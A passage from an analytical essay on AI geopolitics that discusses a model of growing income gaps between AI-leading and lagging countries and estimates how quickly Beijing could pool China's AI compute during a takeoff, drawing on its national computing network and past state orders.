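Here λ (lambda) is the rate at which the gap grows or shrinks on its own, and β (beta) is how much a country learns from using AI. If λ is negative, ideas spread and the follower catches up. If it is positive, better AI speeds up its own improvement and the gap widens. Measured on a logarithmic scale, a gap left alone halves in about 2.3 years when λ is −0.3 and doubles in about 1.4 years when λ is 0.5.

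Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 sets of parameters, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about 40 to 60 percent of the runs, depending on the head start and how quickly investment responded, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share from 46 to 62 percent. In about a fifth of all runs, the gap tended to close.

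Those percentages depend mostly on how likely self-reinforcing progress is, which the model takes as an input, so they are not forecasts. He drew λ evenly from the range between −0.3 and 0.5, which gave about five-eighths of the runs self-reinforcing progress by assumption. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 came from that group. Roughly 78 percent of the self-reinforcing runs ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others.

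Even the self-reinforcing runs were slow by the standards of takeoff. In Sytsma's online article, the median time to a hundredfold income gap was about 10 years, though some runs took only three. When the leader got there through investment and wider use of AI, the median was 14.5 years. A state could lose the race to superintelligence long before the income gap grew that large.

He also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. A strong effort to slow the leader's research and limit its hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the runs without self-reinforcing progress, but in only about 12 percent of the runs with it. Limiting the spread of the leader's AI to other countries was much less effective.

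Sytsma concludes that early, weaker responses work better than late, strong ones, because a small gap has less momentum behind it. His detailed results are a little more mixed. Without self-reinforcing progress, a strong response worked about equally well across a range of early starting points. Timing mattered more when progress was self-reinforcing. In that case, a strong response that started early prevented a hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time, and its success rate fell quickly with delay.

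The model measures income, not military power or progress towards superintelligence. It doesn't include pooling, because each economy has a single level of technology and so no rival laboratories to combine. The responses Sytsma tested work by holding the leader back, whereas pooling would strengthen the laggard's own best project. His results on timing therefore apply to pooling only by analogy, but the analogy is reasonable where progress is self-reinforcing, since a laggard that waits has a wider gap to close with the same chips. The laggard would do better to pool before takeoff, while American laboratories still publish some of their research and the US government has no urgent reason to combine them.

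## How quickly China could pool its compute

Beijing could probably take command of most of China's AI compute within one to three months of the first signal, but it would need roughly five to twelve months to put it into joint use. The government can make companies stop doing something within days, but when it has told them to combine their equipment or restructure, the work has taken more than a year.

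### The plan for a national computing network

China has been linking its data centers since February 2022, when it launched a program to process data from the crowded east at sites in the west. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, published on 9 June 2026, describes a much larger plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centers over five years. State-owned carriers such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centers and link them into one network by 2028. Huawei and other domestic suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including the AI chips. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the plan was still in early discussions.

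Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traces the sum to January 2025, when officials presenting guidelines for data infrastructure predicted about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. That is about $60 billion a year, or 8 percent of the $760 billion that the largest American cloud companies were due to invest in 2026. The real gap is smaller, because building is cheaper in China and the Chinese figure leaves out private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

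Later official statements describe more investment but less state control. Nine days after Bloomberg's report, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, said that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network (中国网's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设*, 2026). In August, an official at one of its research centers predicted 4 trillion yuan of direct investment between 2026 and 2030, mostly from non-government investors (HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年*). On 26 November, three agencies issued a roadmap with 2030 as its target year. It still lists a unified national platform for monitoring and scheduling compute among its goals (Global Times' *China Unveils 2030 Roadmap for Next-generation Networks, Eyes 6G Rollout*, 2026).

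Suppose takeoff began in January 2027. A one-year takeoff would end before 2028, so the linked network would probably arrive too late. A three-year takeoff would leave one to two years to use the network if the builders kept to Bloomberg's date, but hardly any time if they finished in 2030. However, a government that expected superintelligence within a year would not wait for the network, and would have to pool its existing data centers using whatever links they already had.

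### What the network does so far

Officials can already see much of the country's compute from one place. By July 2026 the network's monitoring and dispatch platform had connected to about 70 percent of China's AI compute, according to *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. HK01 reports that a test version of the platform was in trial operation in August. Knowing where the chips are would save Beijing time when it issued an order, but monitoring them doesn't give anyone the right to run work on them.

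A second platform works more like an online shop. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that over 200 providers offer more than 2,000 computing products there, and that it is steadily connecting to the platforms of 31 provincial-level regions. A third platform, which the industry ministry described in November, had gathered 362 exaflops of compute by the end of September. 聯合新聞網's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026) puts China's AI compute at that time at 2,592 exaflops. If the two figures count the same kind of compute, this platform covers about 14 percent of the total.

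An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. If the Chinese figures count 16-bit calculations, as such statistics usually do, an exaflop is roughly what 1,000 H100s can do, and China had the equivalent of about 1.9 million H100s at the end of March. That is well below the 3 million used earlier to compare the two countries. At that size, a pool of all China's compute would have been slightly smaller than the lowest estimate of OpenAI's share of the world's compute.

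So far the network mostly schedules separate jobs. A customer in Shanghai can send work to Zhengzhou, in central China, and get the results back. An executive at Sugon, the company behind the Zhengzhou site, told Xinhua that moving work between centers and smoothing out peaks in demand had raised the use of the network's chips from less than 50 percent to full capacity. This is the supplier's own claim, but even part of that gain would be equivalent to adding many new chips.

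Scheduling alone is difficult. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, says that matching different kinds of work to the right chips is a very complex optimization problem, partly because the data may be far from the chips (杨 (2026), in *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂*). In the same newspaper, Fang Lei of the computing provider DataCanvas argues that customers should combine sites themselves, since they care most about cost. For example, a company training a model could rent chips from two providers and connect them over a fast private line.

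A network that only schedules jobs could still run automated researchers and small experiments during a takeoff. Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen already runs a research network that joins computing centers in more than 20 cities. People's Daily's *中国の知能演算能力は世界トップレベル* says tens of thousands of researchers use the laboratory's services. Those researchers bring their own projects, but a joint AI project would have to decide which experiments to run across all the centers.

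### The long-distance network test

Liu Yunjie, a leading network scientist, wants to go further and turn the country's data centers into a single supercomputer. In an October article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, he argued that China cannot copy the Western approach of relying on the best chips, so it should make up for weaker ones by connecting more of them. Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* translates the article.

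The best-known demonstration of such a network is a test that Chinese state media reported in December 2025. Scientists sent 72 terabytes of data from a radio telescope in Guizhou to Hubei in about 1.6 hours, compared with an estimated 699 days over the ordinary internet. The first figure works out at 100 gigabits per second:

72 trillion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 5,760 seconds = 100 billion bits per second

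The same calculation for 699 days gives only about 10 megabits per second, slower than many home connections. The claimed ten-thousandfold improvement therefore comes from comparing the test with an extremely slow connection. China's main computing links already run at 400 gigabits per second, and the test would have used a quarter of one link's capacity.

Still, 100 gigabits per second would be enough for low-communication training. In the earlier example of two sites training a trillion-parameter model, each exchange of updates would take 160 seconds instead of 16. The sites would spend 14 percent of their time waiting if they exchanged updates every 100 steps, and 3 percent if they did so every 500.

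Liu also cites Chinese tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometers apart was 98 percent as efficient as training in a single cluster. These tests are more relevant to pooling than the file transfer, and they fit Google's finding that distance need not slow training much. But Liu is promoting this technology, and the tests don't establish how well the method would work with hundreds of thousands of chips from several makers.

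Computers send data in packets, and traditional networks lose some of them. According to Liu, losing more than 0.5 percent of packets cuts transmission efficiency by half, and losing more than 1 percent cuts it almost to zero, which helps explain why a special network matters. Beijing could probably reserve low-loss links between the country's largest sites quickly because state-owned carriers run the main network. The NDRC says data takes less than 20 milliseconds to travel between any two of the eight national computing hubs.

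### Provinces, companies and mismatched chips

Regions built much of China's compute for themselves, to different standards. Until recently, officials had no clear count of it, according to *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (周, 2026). Provinces have their own reasons to build, such as jobs, investment and prestige. When Xi Jinping visited a computing hub in Inner Mongolia in October, he warned against disorderly expansion and self-defeating competition. A national order could override a provincial government, but it would not make the province's equipment compatible with its neighbor's.

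Some of these centers have spare capacity while companies elsewhere can't get enough. Liu wants the western sites used more, and a co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, has warned that hurried construction could leave data centers idle. Tencent missed its investment target in 2025 because it couldn't buy enough AI chips. Spare capacity and shortages can exist together because chips differ in quality and location. A government could take over idle centers first without upsetting many customers, but it would probably get the chips that companies wanted least.

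Private companies own much of the best hardware. By one estimate, ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024. A pool for AI research would need private data centers most, but Bloomberg found it unclear how the state network would work alongside them. It helps that a few companies hold so many of the best chips, because the government could get many of them by dealing with three or four companies instead of dozens of provincial operators.

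Domestic chips are harder to combine. In October 2026 Sugon and more than ten partners won approval to draft China's first national standard for managing a widely used type of high-speed cluster network. 聯合新聞網's *為「算力大動脈」打基礎 陸首個RDMA高速網絡國家標準立項* explains that different makers' systems don't work together and that faults are hard to find. Communication can take 30 to 50 percent of the time in large distributed training runs, so a poor network can waste many chips.

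DeepSeek's experience suggests that changing chips may take a long time. Officials steered the company toward Huawei's chips for training, but it eventually went back to Nvidia's, according to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*. Domestic chips may be good enough to run finished models. A pool could therefore train models on Nvidia chips and run automated researchers on Huawei's, which would avoid much of the work of rewriting code.

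China also can't quickly make up for these problems with more chips. SMIC's most advanced stable production process was running at more than 93 percent of capacity in mid-2026, and Huawei was short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei shipped about 812,000 chips in 2025. Each chip in Huawei's new 1,024-chip system does about half as many 8-bit calculations per second as an H100, based on the figures in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026).

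Even so, China's AI compute grew about 2.5-fold in the year to September 2026, doubling roughly every nine months. If that continued, redirecting new chips to one project would work about as quickly as in the United States. The industry ministry's target of 9,800 exaflops by 2030 is much less ambitious (联合早报's *中国拟有序部署十万卡级智算集群 加大国产晶片适配力度*). If growth slowed to just meet it, each doubling would take more than two years, and redirecting new chips would be fast enough only for a long takeoff.

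### How fast Beijing gets what it orders

The Chinese government has repeatedly changed which chips Chinese companies buy. In August 2025 officials urged them to avoid Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to late October, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter to late April. Uncertainty over American export licenses also contributed to the fall. In September the internet regulator reportedly told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, and the companies told their suppliers to stop the work.

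Beijing also tightened its rules for data centers quickly. In August 2025 it required them to get at least half of their chips from domestic makers. By November it had banned foreign AI chips from state-funded projects and reportedly ordered builders to remove them from projects less than 30 percent complete. Tom's Hardware doesn't report when the builders complied. These orders show how much authority Beijing has, but they also reduce the compute available to pool. By June 2026 Nvidia had not begun shipping its more powerful H200 chip to China, even though Washington had agreed to the sales.

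Officials have also controlled researchers' movements. By mid-March 2025, about two months after DeepSeek released R1, its parent company was reportedly holding some employees' passports. Staff who can't leave the country have less power to resist a merger than OpenAI's staff had in 2023. They could still resign or work slowly, and holding their passports wouldn't make them share ideas with former rivals.

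Forcing companies to reorganize took far longer. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before it was due. The restructuring that followed lasted until July 2023.

The closest Chinese parallel to pooling compute is the pooling of mobile phone masts. In July 2014 the three mobile carriers set up a company, now called China Tower, to own masts that they had built separately. They handed over their existing masts at the end of October 2015, more than 15 months later, even though the state controlled all three carriers. Pooling compute during a takeoff might be faster, because the carriers faced no emergency and had to settle a price, which a government could put off. But it might also be slower, because AI laboratories would have to change how they worked, while the masts could stay where they were and keep doing the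 same job.

| Order | What it required | Time to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid Nvidia's H20, 2025 | Stop buying a chip | Sales close to zero within about three months |
| Stop testing another Nvidia chip, 2025 | End tests and orders | Apparently days |
| Ant Group, 2020–23 | Halt a listing, then restructure | The listing stopped at once; restructuring took 32 months |
| China Tower, 2014–15 | Combine three carriers' masts | More than 15 months |
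| DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips | Train on different hardware | It went back to Nvidia |

China can also build quickly. A computing site in Zhengzhou began a trial in February 2026 and had doubled to 60,000 domestic AI chips by April, according to 24 Chasa's *Най-големият изчислителен клъстер в Китай влезе в експлоатация*. Global Times' *Small build, massive computing* reports that on 10 July Sugon completed a 100,000-chip cluster connected to that site. This pace is close to xAI's in Memphis, but the dates don't include earlier construction. If Sugon's chips were as powerful as Huawei's new ones, the whole cluster would equal about 50,000 H100s, less than a fifth of Colossus 1.

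Model weights may be easier to pool in China than in the United States because several leading Chinese companies publish theirs. Alibaba has released models openly since 2023, and users have downloaded them more than 600 million times, according to People's Daily. Engineers in a joint project would already know how to run many of its members' models. But companies could stop publishing as takeoff approached, and publishing weights doesn't reveal the failed experiments and training methods that a rival would most want to see.

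### China's pooling time by degree

The estimates below count from the first signal, as the American timetables do. They use measured handover times where possible, but the times for decisions and integration are based on judgment.

| Degree of pooling | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 1 month | 3 months |
| Access | 3 months | 7 months |
| Joint use | 5 months | 12 months |

In the fast case, Beijing takes a month to notice takeoff, decide what to do and issue orders. The companies hand over their data centers in two months, as SpaceX was due to do for Anthropic, and engineers need another two to start a joint research program. Huawei's chips mostly run finished models, so the engineers don't have to make every chip work on the same training run. In the slow case, leaders take three months to act because they doubt the evidence of takeoff or disagree about which company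 should lead. The handover takes four months, and combining different chips and rival teams takes five more.

Beijing may find it harder than Washington to notice that takeoff has begun. If it begins inside an American laboratory that keeps its best models private, Chinese officials will have to rely on spies, public clues or their own companies' progress. But they could start pooling compute before they had proof. China has been preparing a national computing network for years, and an American move to combine laboratories would be a clear warning.

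The six months assumed earlier for a laggard is therefore plausible, but near the fast end of the range. In the fast case, China would finish eight and a half months before an unprepared American government whose companies resisted. In the slow case, that lead would shrink to six weeks, and an American government whose companies cooperated would finish four months before China. A prepared American government would finish first in either case.

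In a one-year takeoff that started with the first signal, China would have seven months to use its pool in the fast case and none in the slow case. In a three-year takeoff, it would have at least two years. But with so little compute, it would catch up only slowly even if it finished pooling first. Beijing might do better to combine three or four private companies and leave the provincial centers for later. That would bring together much of its best hardware and many of its best researchers, with far fewer sites to integrate.

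No other state has enough compute of its own for its pooling time to matter much. Even all the European Union's chips would fall well short. South Korea's government and companies agreed in October 2025 to buy more than 260,000 Nvidia chips, but even if each matched two and a half H100s, they would provide less than 40 percent of the compute OpenAI had at the end of that year. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building very large data centers, but they depend on American chips, and American companies will use much of the capacity. A Gulf government could seize a data center on its soil, but it would have few of the researchers needed to use it for a takeoff, and the US government could stop further chip shipments.
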